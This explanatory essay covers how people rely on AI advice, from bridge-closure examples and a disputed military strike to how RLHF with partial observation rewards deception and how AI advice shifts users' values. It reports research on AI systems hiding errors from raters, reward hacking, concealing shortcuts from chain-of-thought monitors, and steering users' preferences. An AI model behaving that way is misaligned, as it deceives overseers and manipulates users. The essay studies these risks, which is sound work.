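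Knowing more about the situation can help people deal with advice they cannot check. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) found this in a simulated Mars landing. Participants played a spacecraft commander and decided whether to land a probe along a path an AI had proposed. Some saw only charts of the path. Others first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the probe's angle of entry into the atmosphere, and some of this group also had to answer questions about what they saw. Everyone judged the path before learning the AI's verdict, then made a final decision.

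The study had two versions, each with 90 participants. In one, the AI's verdict was always right. In the other, it was right 60% of the time and failed under a condition that participants did not know about. People who first received the background information made better judgements both before and after learning the verdict. They were also better at recognising where the AI went wrong, and their trust matched its reliability more closely.

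The Mars experiment divided 90 people among six groups of about 15, so small differences between the groups mean little. The background information was also easy to read. The experiment is therefore evidence for giving operators more information about the situation, and does not show that they can manage without it. A road authority could show its operators the weather, the traffic and the last inspection before the AI's recommendation appears. It could also ask them to record an estimate first, to measure how far the recommendation moved them. Everyone in the experiment recorded an estimate first, so the results do not show whether doing so improves decisions.

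Reminding people what information the AI lacks takes less effort than gathering more evidence. Child-protection workers who used a risk score told researchers they were unsure which information it included. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested such reminders on 664 people who predicted house prices (*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, 2023). Participants saw a model's prediction and eight facts about each house, some of which the model did not have. They practised on 12 houses, learning the real price after each, and then predicted the prices of 12 more.

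People predicting house prices were more likely to combine a model's prediction with their own judgement if they saw reminders of what the model lacked as they worked, but their predictions were no more accurate. Learning during practice that the model lacked some information made predictions worse among people with less experience of browsing houses for sale. Continual reminders of exactly which facts were missing reduced this harm. A person can know that the model lacks a fact without knowing how much that fact should change the price, and people with little experience may adjust too much.

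In the house-price task, people had facts that the model lacked, whereas the bridge operator also has to allow for facts that only the AI has. A prompt for the operator could list the evidence that only the AI used, the evidence that only the operator has, and the evidence they share. In the cracked-bridge example, the shared list would include the inspection report, so the operator would know not to count it twice by tripling the odds again. Holstein and colleagues' results are a reason to test such a prompt on real decisions before relying on it.

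### When overruling the AI is risky for the operator

Operators may also follow advice they believe is wrong because they fear being blamed if they overrule it and the outcome is bad. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's recommendation may face more criticism if the defendant then commits a crime than a judge who followed a recommendation to release. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this as an extra penalty for mistakes that go against the recommendation.

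For the bridge, suppose that a collapse after the operator had overruled the AI would cost the operator 150 in blame, on top of the 100 for the collapse itself. Once the AI has recommended closure, the operator will close the bridge if

250p > 5, or p > 0.02.

The operator's threshold for closing the bridge has fallen from a 5% risk of collapse to 2%. At a risk of 3%, they will close it even though the closure costs more than the expected damage. The AI can cause this just by recommending closure, without convincing evidence. An AI that puts too much weight on a collapse would therefore get the decision it prefers more often.

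McLaughlin and Spiess show that the best recommendation can differ from the decision the algorithm would make on its own. If people are afraid to overrule cautious advice, the algorithm should usually give such advice less often. It can also withhold its recommendation when it is least certain which decision is better. The person then has no default to overrule and can make full use of what they know. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if withholding a recommendation carries no penalty, some policy of this kind does at least as well as either the person or the algorithm deciding alone.

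Withholding a risk estimate also deprives the operator of information, so someone who is not afraid to overrule the AI would make worse decisions. In the cases left to people, Agarwal and colleagues found no benefit in hiding any of the AI's estimates from the fact-checkers, who faced no blame for disagreeing with it. Where blame is the problem, an organisation could instead protect operators who record good reasons for overruling the advice. This fits Fok and Weld's view that reliance can be sensible even when the outcome is bad.

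The operator also has to know what it means when the AI makes no recommendation. If the AI makes none whenever it estimates the risk at between 3% and 7%, an operator who assumes that no recommendation means the bridge is safe will leave some dangerous bridges open. In those cases, the screen should show that the AI is too unsure to make a recommendation.

### Choosing recommendations by how people respond

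McLaughlin and Spiess later went further, choosing each recommendation for the decision it was likely to produce. They tested this with 1,083 people, who each made hiring decisions about 25 fictional applicants. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications. Someone using either the role or the personality type alone could be right 76% of the time.

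Personality type E shows how the method works. Three of the five applicants of this type were good, so an algorithm deciding alone would hire all five. But two of the good ones were engineers, whom participants already knew to be good, and only one of the other three was good. So "don't hire" is the more useful recommendation for type E, as long as participants ignore it for engineers.

Participants were right 69.5% of the time without recommendations, 76.2% when the algorithm recommended what it would have done itself, and 81.6% with recommendations designed this way. Two other designs, which gave no recommendation for some personality types, reached 78.8% and 80.1%. People and algorithms can therefore do better together than either alone, even in a decision task, if the advice fits what people already know.

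An obvious objection to this method is that the algorithm chooses its message for the effect on the listener, as an adviser with hidden goals would. For type E, it recommends rejecting an applicant who, on its own evidence, is more likely to be good than bad. McLaughlin and Spiess themselves compare the strategic withholding of advice to Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how one person can influence another's decisions by choosing what information to reveal.

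But the participants knew what the algorithm was doing. Their screens listed its recommendation for every personality type and reminded them that it did not know the role, so they could understand "don't hire" as advice about the roles where they were unsure. The benefits were clearer among participants who correctly answered questions about how their algorithm worked, so the method did not depend on misleading them. Agarwal and colleagues consider another method, exaggerating the AI's probabilities to make up for people's weak response to them. They note that its benefit may fade as people learn that the figures are not calibrated.

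Disclosing an AI's rule helps less when the rule is too complicated to fit on a screen. Disclosure also doesn't settle whose goals the advice serves. McLaughlin and Spiess choose recommendations that do best by the designer's measure of success, even if the person deciding wants something else. For the advice to serve the operator's intent, the operator would have to choose that measure. The operator should also be able to see the AI's own estimate beside the recommendation, to tell when the two differ.

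Designers also need to find out how people respond to advice. If they know only what people decide without help, they can recommend the opposite wherever reversing those decisions would be better on average. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this is the safest approach if people are at least as likely to accept advice when their own decision is wrong as when it is right. In the hiring task, however, the most successful design recommended against hiring type E applicants, while this approach would recommend hiring them because 53% of those whom unassisted participants rejected were good.

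Designers can learn how people respond to different kinds of recommendation by testing several and comparing the decisions that follow. The tests also produce evidence about which messages change people's minds. An AI whose goals differ from those of the people it advises could use that evidence to manipulate them.

### The strike on a school in Minab

It can be hard to tell what part an AI's advice played in a decision, as in a disputed case from the 2026 war on Iran. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Palantir's Maven, a military system that uses AI, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute that strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

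Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

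The causes named in the press reports would need different remedies. If the system and its human reviewers both relied on outdated intelligence, their agreement was no evidence that the target was valid. Reviewing the same file more carefully might not have helped, but a recent image from another source might have. If people ignored warnings, the necessary information existed but did not change the decision. If they relied too much on the AI, they may have followed advice they had reason to question.

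A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but several teams may have worked at the same time, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a particular target. Investigators would need to know what the system recommended, which evidence the reviewers could see, how old that evidence was and whether anyone objected. They would need to know this even if a human made the final decision, because that person may have had no independent way to check the target.

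## What happens when AI is trained on the approval of people who see only part

People's reactions to AI advice also shape the next version of the AI. Developers train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters choose which of two outputs they prefer. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those choices, then train the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters can see everything that matters to them, the AI learns what they value.

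Raters often see much less than the AI does. When ChatGPT searches the web, users don't see the pages it has read, but they can give its answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to train on that feedback. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce a mathematical study of what RLHF teaches an AI in such cases.

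### Training on how good the work looks

Lang and colleagues assume that raters form a belief about what happened from the part they can see, and judge the work by its average value under that belief. The score is then

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

Here s is everything that happened, and O(s) is what the rater sees of it. The sum runs over every possible course of events s′. B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability the rater gives to s′ after seeing O(s), and G(s′) is how good s′ would be by the rater's own values. Ordinary RLHF treats the rater's choices as if they were based on s, so it learns G_obs when it should learn G.

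More feedback does not correct this. In the model, a rater prefers the first of two outputs with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is its lead in apparent value and β measures how consistently the rater picks the better-looking one. If β is 1, an output with a lead of 2 wins 88% of comparisons. With enough comparisons, developers can recover the exact differences in apparent value, G_obs, from such percentages, but this does not bring them closer to the true value, G.

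Lang and colleagues define two ways in which an AI's policy, its rule for what to do in each situation, can go wrong compared with the best policy. Under deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the AI's work by more on average, and the AI gets a higher score. Under overjustification, raters underestimate its work by less on average, but the work is worth less. A PhD student would overjustify by spending all of a weekly one-hour meeting with their supervisor on last week's work. The supervisor would be better informed, but they would have no time to discuss what to do next. An AI that monitors a bridge might inflate its performance by leaving a doubtful gauge reading out of its report, or overjustify by sending the operator forty pages of readings.

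Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these faults must appear when RLHF selects a wrong policy. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater and that training finds a policy with the highest possible average score. It compares this policy with a truly best policy that does not have the highest score. The proof rests on a simple identity:

average score = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation.

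The selected policy has a higher score than the best policy but a lower true value. It therefore either produces more overestimation than the best policy does, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification. The result also covers methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model.

Training favours whatever gets a higher score, so an AI can deceive in this sense without planning to. This differs from an assistant shortening a list to help its user, because here the AI is rewarded for the rater's false belief. The problem would disappear if raters knew the AI's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, because they could then work out its average performance without watching it. Lang and colleagues regard these conditions as unrealistic.

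### A log with no error message

In the main example, an AI assistant has installed a graphics driver on a user's computer, which is worth 1 point. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, software for graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages during the installation, but a hidden failure subtracts 6. The rater sees only the log. If the log shows that the driver was installed and contains nothing about CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped CUDA or hid a failure.

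Suppose the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees such a log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. The log then looks worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2,

while a log with a visible error is worth 1 − 5 = −4. A failure therefore looks better if the assistant hides it. A success appears in the log either way, so hiding errors gets the highest score overall. The table compares this case with one in which the installation rarely works and the rater is more suspicious:

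| After installing the driver | True value, 50% chance of success | Score, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% chance of success | Score, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training leads the AI to hide errors, although installing with visible errors is worth more. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5. Training stops favoring hidden errors once the rater's suspicion exceeds 5/6, or about 83%, because a log that omits CUDA then looks worse to the rater than a visible failure. The general threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra loss from hiding a failure, so it is lower for raters who mind hidden failures more.

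More suspicion does not always help. In the second case the installation usually fails, so the assistant should stop after the driver. But the rater is 90% sure that a failure was hidden whenever the log doesn't mention CUDA, so stopping gets the worst score. Training therefore teaches the assistant to attempt the installation and leave any errors visible. This is called overjustification, because the assistant attempts something that will probably fail just to show that it is hiding nothing. If the chance of success is above zero but below a third, no level of suspicion leads ordinary RLHF to the right policy, because hiding errors produces the same log as stopping if the installation fails and a much better one if it works.

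Misplaced trust can also teach an AI to do less. In a second example, an assistant has installed Python and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful installation normally leaves no message. The assistant can produce a longer log that confirms the installation, but the user would rather not read one. If raters assume that NumPy is installed whenever the log shows no errors, the assistant learns to skip the installation. If they assume NumPy is missing unless the log confirms it, the assistant learns to produce the longer log.

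### Accounting for what the rater could not see

Developers who know what raters believe can look for the values that would explain their choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of the two examples:

| Task | Rater's belief about a log that omits the second package | Best action | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
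| CUDA, 50% chance of success | 50% hidden failure | Install, errors visible | Install, errors hidden | Install, errors hidden |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success | 90% hidden failure | Stop | Install, errors visible | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 90% successful installation | Install, short log | Stop | Install, short log |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 10% successful installation | Install, short log | Install, long log | Install, short log |

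Ordinary RLHF led to the wrong policy in all four cases, and modelling the rater's belief led to the right one in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three, the second CUDA case, to luck. The learning program also received the simulated rater's exact beliefs and choice probabilities, which no developer has for real people.

The remaining error would persist even with unlimited feedback. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so only the average value of the two kinds of success can be learned from the rater's choices. Suppose the rater considers them equally likely. Each is really worth 10, but the rater would make the same choices if a success with errors visible were worth 0 and one with errors hidden were worth 20. An AI trained on the second set of values would hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this leftover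 uncertainty the ambiguity, defined as the set of all changes to the values that leave the rater's average for each possible log the same. The CUDA example has this ambiguity, but in the NumPy example the other logs provide enough information to rule it out.

Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. They also construct a case with ambiguity in which values that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF. To handle ambiguity, developers would need another reason to prefer one set of values, or would have to make the AI act cautiously where the feedback leaves several possibilities open.

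Finding out what raters believe is also difficult, because beliefs differ between people and nobody forms a belief about each of the thousands of lines in a real log. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters expect about the few features they care about, such as whether the software works. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) concludes that when a system has to estimate things it cannot observe, including what users believe, the benefit depends on how accurate the estimates are and what feedback is available.

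*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes the simpler precaution of training the reward model only on what the rater saw. If the reward model is trained on the full record, some of the work that raters approved will contain errors hidden from them, and the model may learn that raters like hidden errors. If it learns from visible errors that raters dislike failure, it might later penalize hidden failures too when given a full record. This is so far a theoretical possibility.

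### Evidence from language models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people. They used RLHF to train small language models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. These judges had access to the evidence but little time to examine it. They had three minutes for an answer, with the text in front of them, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run.

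After the model was trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its work, though the work's correctness barely changed. They accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. Their acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

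On programming tasks, the AI was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests, because people tended to rely on a few simple tests of their own. After training, its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all three to five tests that a person wrote. When it answered questions wrongly, it gave more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence than before.

The question-answering results are weaker than they appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it never gave the reward model the text. It gave the AI only the beginning, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they used a newer model and gave the full text to both the AI and the reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer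 model but the shortened text, accuracy stayed close to chance. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests on people.

Wen and colleagues explain, in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they withheld the text from the reward model to imitate raters without time to check a long article. That is a reasonable model of many raters, but it does not justify hiding most of the text from the AI. An AI that cannot find the answer can only learn to sound right, but operators worry about an AI that has the evidence and misreports it. The programming result is more convincing. The set-up cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

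Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this reasoning for shortcuts, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models whenever their reasoning mentioned a shortcut left most of the misbehaviour in place and led them to hide their intent. The accompanying paper, *CoT Monitoring*, reports that such penalties can improve behaviour when training is light.

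Google later observed a similar effect by accident. Its safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The model used terms related to shortcuts 61% less often, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1).

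This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the fall. A human rater who disapproves only of what they can see creates the same incentive, although the penalty here was not a human judgement.

Habits learned this way may not spread to everything a model does. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment by Qi and colleagues, in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the most easily gamed tasks they could find. The model cheated on other graded tasks but still refused ordinary users' harmful requests. The researchers could get it to comply by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. An operator who rates every recommendation might look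 like such a grader to the AI.

Developers can also make cheating much rarer. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports tests by the security startup Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while several other models cheated at least 10% of the time. The testers can count only the cheating they recognise.

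### Inspecting more, asking the AI and waiting for results

Developers could also have someone inspect a random sample of the AI's work in full. In the first CUDA case, suppose an inspector examines a share f of all runs and training rewards the average score. A hidden failure scores −5 if the inspector examines it and −2 otherwise, compared with −4 for an open failure. Hiding errors stops paying when

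−5f − 2(1 − f) < −4, or f > 2/3.

Inspecting two-thirds of all runs would rarely be practical. If the inspector scores a hidden failure at −52, inspecting just over 4% is enough. But this score greatly exaggerates how bad a hidden failure is, so an inspector who sometimes mistakes honest work for a hidden failure could make the AI justify itself too much.

The inspection also has to be more thorough than the ordinary rating. Wen and colleagues warn that a model's answers can fool developers who spot-check them, just as they can fool raters. The models they trained on actual correctness became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* reports an experiment in which just ten verified answers, used as examples to imitate, restored most of the ability that a model had learned to conceal.

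Raters could also ask the AI what it did. This would help if the AI answered truthfully, but getting it to do so is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Wen and colleagues used a probe to try to detect misleading programs from a model's internal activity. The probe worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF.

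Developers can train a model to admit its shortcuts. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, first taught models to acknowledge when a hint in a question had influenced them. They then rewarded the models for following hints to wrong answers. Only 6% of the answers exploited a hint without admitting it, compared with 88% for models without the first stage. The models with the first stage admitted the influence of hints 94% of the time, so developers could see the problem and correct the reward. Penalising the admissions instead would risk repeating Google's accident.

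More explanation can also make a checker less effective. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a British government test in which one AI checked another's actions for violations. The checker missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI, whose models took part, has not published the number of cases or explained why the checker missed more. Raters who question an AI therefore need a way to compare its answers with what it did.

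The remaining option is to wait for results before rating the work. *RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF can go wrong whenever raters are uncertain about what happened or what will follow, and proposes hindsight feedback based on simulated consequences. Simulation avoids the wait, but the feedback is only as good as the simulation. Real results are more reliable when an independent measurement exists. The programs that detect weak hearts were trained to match measurements from heart scans, so training did not reward readings that merely looked convincing to a cardiologist.

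Waiting to rate an AI helps only if the missing information eventually appears. A user who rates the assistant a week later may notice a hidden CUDA failure if it has broken another program, but not if the suppressed message was its only trace. A road authority could wait to rate its AI's warnings until engineers have looked inside the bridges it closed. But an AI trained on those ratings could get good ratings by warning only about damage that is easy to find, unless the engineers also look inside some bridges for which it gave no warning.

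## How a team's decisions can move away from what its people value

An AI that changes in response to people's feedback also changes those people through its advice. After a year of working with it, operators may decide differently even in cases where they can see all the evidence. In decision drift, a team's decisions gradually move away from what its people would choose if they were fully informed. This is hard to recognise because people's decisions also change when they learn.

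Suppose that the road authority has many old bridges, and that each day an operator decides whether to close one of them for a week. As before, a closure costs 5 and a collapse costs 100, so the operator's threshold is 5%. The AI counts a collapse as 500 and recommends closure above 1%. On 970 of 1,000 days the risk is below 1% or above 5%, and the two agree. On the other 30 days the risk is 3%, so a closure costs 5 and averts an expected loss of 3. If the operator follows the AI each time, the authority loses

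30 × (5 − 3) = 60

by the operator's own values.

The 30 closures cost 150, but the expected damage they avert is only 90. No single day's decision looks wrong, because a 3% risk of collapse sounds like a good reason to close a bridge. The AI would probably look right in hindsight too. If the operator had left all 30 bridges open, there would have been a 60% chance of at least one collapse, and after a collapse everyone would have remembered the warning.

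An outsider who sees 30 extra closures cannot tell which of these explanations is true:

| Why the operator now closes these bridges | Actual risk | Weight the operator now gives a collapse | Result by the old values | Result by the present values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gauges revealed a higher risk than the operator had assumed | 8% | 100 | +90 | +90 |
| The operator follows the AI's weighing out of habit | 3% | 100 | −60 | −60 |
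| The operator has come to share the AI's weighing | 3% | 500 | −60 | +300 |

Learning is welcome, because the operator's old values already favoured closing a bridge with an 8% risk. Following the AI out of habit is a loss by any standard the operator holds. If the operator's values have changed, the authority has lost 60 or gained 300, depending on whether the old or new values count.

### Which values count after they change

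One common answer is that an AI should aim at what people would want if they were better informed, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts as a partial solution. This answer covers people who change their minds because they have learned something, but it does not settle how to help someone whose informed preferences still change through "drift, volition, or transformation".

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant follows her earlier instruction, it overrules what she wants now. But if it is trained to maximise her later satisfaction, the easiest way to do so might be to soothe her worries about her health, and she would end up truly satisfied.

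In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one at −100. Seeing it would turn him into a believer, who would rate each further one at +100. His ratings would total 0 after two rounds and +100 after three, so an AI that maximises his total satisfaction, as he rates it at the time, converts him whenever it plans more than two rounds ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for permanent changes. If the person's average satisfaction after the change is higher than anything the AI could achieve without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about.

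The problem remains even if the AI is held to the values a person had at the start. If Bob is already a believer when developers ask what he wants, the AI will keep him a believer. Retraining may not help, because he would ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for serving a person whose values change, and find that each one either risks rewarding unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals allows the AI a course of action only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no AI. Under this rule, the AI could recommend closing a bridge with an 8% risk of collapse, because closure makes sense whether a collapse counts as 100 or 500. It could not push for closure at 3%. In Bob's case, the rule permits the AI only to do nothing.

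The dispute is partly philosophical. If people can be wrong about what matters, as mathematicians can be wrong about a theorem, then an operator who comes to see a collapse as five times worse may have discovered a fact about how bad it is. If there is no such fact, the natural test is whether the operator approves of the change after learning what caused it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?* that each person has to discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its judgement for theirs can do harm even with good intentions.

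A road authority does not need to settle this, because how the change happened matters on all these views. An operator who changed their mind after reading accounts of past collapses can give reasons that colleagues can dispute, while one who simply got used to a thousand recommendations has no reasons to give.

### How people absorb an AI's bias

Habit can change whether people accept a recommendation. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that it also changed what people thought before they saw the AI's answer. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these answers said "more sad" 65% of the time.

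A new group of people answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time on their own. For each of 300 further sets, they then gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. The answers they gave before seeing the network's were "more sad" 51% of the time in the first block of trials and 61% in the last. The network had turned a three-point bias into a fifteen-point one, and this group had picked up most of it.

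The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a three-point bias added, it reproduced that bias without exaggerating it. When they used random answers with the same bias, its output was "more sad" every time, because the most common answer is the best guess when nothing else predicts the label. A team's decisions are probably least consistent in borderline cases, such as the bridges with a 3% risk, so an AI trained on those decisions could exaggerate the team's leanings most where mistakes are hardest to notice.

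People did not pick up a bias from each other in this way. When the second opinion came from another person, the share of "more sad" answers stayed close to its starting level. People changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI, but in only 11% of disagreements with a person. The label explained part of this difference, since people changed their answer in 32% of disagreements when the researchers presented human answers as an AI's.

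An accurate AI can improve people's judgement in the same way. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Working with an always-correct algorithm reduced the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overstated the percentage by about 25 points pushed their estimates up, by about 5 points on average in a longer follow-up. Participants recorded each estimate before they saw the algorithm's, so they were not copying it. They believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

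*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* also found that suggestions that fitted gender stereotypes made people's own choices more stereotyped, while suggestions that went against the stereotypes reversed the tendency. Many people would welcome the reversal, but it happened in the same way as the increase in stereotyping.

These experiments show that people take on an AI's errors without noticing, which the short-run studies of reliance could not show. But the experiments lasted one session or a little more, and the tasks with faces and dots had right answers, so they do not show that people's values change.

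### Opinions after writing with an AI

Experiments on writing bear more directly on values. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and those they gave in a survey afterwards.

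A larger study of 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, extended this to subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. The assistant completed people's sentences with arguments for one side. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who had the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. This was true even of those who accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

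Learning from the arguments in the suggestions cannot explain the whole change, because the same suggestions had less effect when people read them as ordinary text. Some of the change came from having the AI's view appear in the middle of their own writing. The survey came right after the task, so the study doesn't show how long the change lasted.

Warnings did not help. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. In another experiment, however, reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. ChatGPT was less persuasive to those who had read that its training data favoured the opposing party.

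The two results are compatible. People talking to ChatGPT could see that it was arguing with them, and the warning linked it to a political opponent, whereas an autocomplete suggestion does not look like an argument. Warnings also carry a risk. The researchers had told ChatGPT to be truthful and to argue for the view most economists hold, so the warning made people resist advice that was probably sound. An operator who has been warned about the AI's caution might likewise start leaving bridges open when the risk is 8%.

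### Losing the means to object

An operator who still counts a collapse as 100 can object to a closure only if they can tell a 3% risk from an 8% one. That takes practice at reading gauge records and inspection reports, and an operator who accepts the AI's figure every day does not get that practice. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill matters when people need it to see their situation accurately, judge it or act on their values. They add that some losses do not matter, and give the example of people who rely on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars. Their study did not measure any loss of skill.

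Some evidence suggests that people keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images in a simulated medical task with advice from a biased AI. When they later worked without it, they made the same kind of mistake. Taking the AI away for a day would therefore not show what the operators would have thought if they had never used it.

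Retraining can then make the change permanent. Suppose developers train the next version on the authority's 1,000 decisions. In the records, the operator closes bridges at a risk of 3%, which makes sense only if a collapse counts as at least 5/0.03, or about 167. The developers would greatly overestimate how much the operator cares about collapses. The new AI would fit the records better than one that used the operator's real weight of 100, so a check against past decisions would make it appear well aligned.

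People can also stop considering some of their options. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, explored this in a computer simulation. A simulated person chose repeatedly among four actions that were equally good in the long run, while the value the person placed on each action drifted at random. Without an AI, the person kept choosing all four over 10,000 steps.

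Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI that recommended whichever action it estimated the person valued most, and each recommendation slightly raised the value the person placed on that action. Each nudge was 1/200 as large as the random influence, but by the end the person was choosing a single action. The nudges added up because they pushed in one direction, whereas random changes largely cancel out. Each nudge also made the AI more likely to recommend the same action again. Giving the AI a fixed picture of the person's original values reduced the effect but didn't prevent it. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift any value preserved more of the choices.

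The researchers built the nudge into the simulation, so the result does not show whether real advisers have this effect or how strong it would be. It does show that a small influence may not be harmless if it always follows what people already prefer. In the simulation, all four actions were equally good, so the person lost variety but no reward. Real options are rarely equally good. At a 3% risk, the weight limit from the earlier example would have an expected total cost of 1.75, compared with 3 for leaving the bridge open. If the AI only ever discusses closure, the operators may forget that weight limits exist. The authority would then lose 1.25 on each of the 30 days, even if the AI weighed a collapse exactly as the operators do.

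### Signs of drift in real use

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude, the AI system studied. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work there, had an AI model rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 to find those in which Claude might give users false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that depend on their values. No person read the conversations, but on a test set the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

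Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages and said how many hours to wait before sending them, and users appeared to send them as written. Some later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

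The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found people acting on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and regretting actions that did not fit their values in 0.018%. They found no clear case of someone's value judgements changing against their own values. This is weak reassurance, because the method depended on users coming back to complain, and a person whose values had shifted would have no reason to. The researchers could also see only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed a slow change over months.

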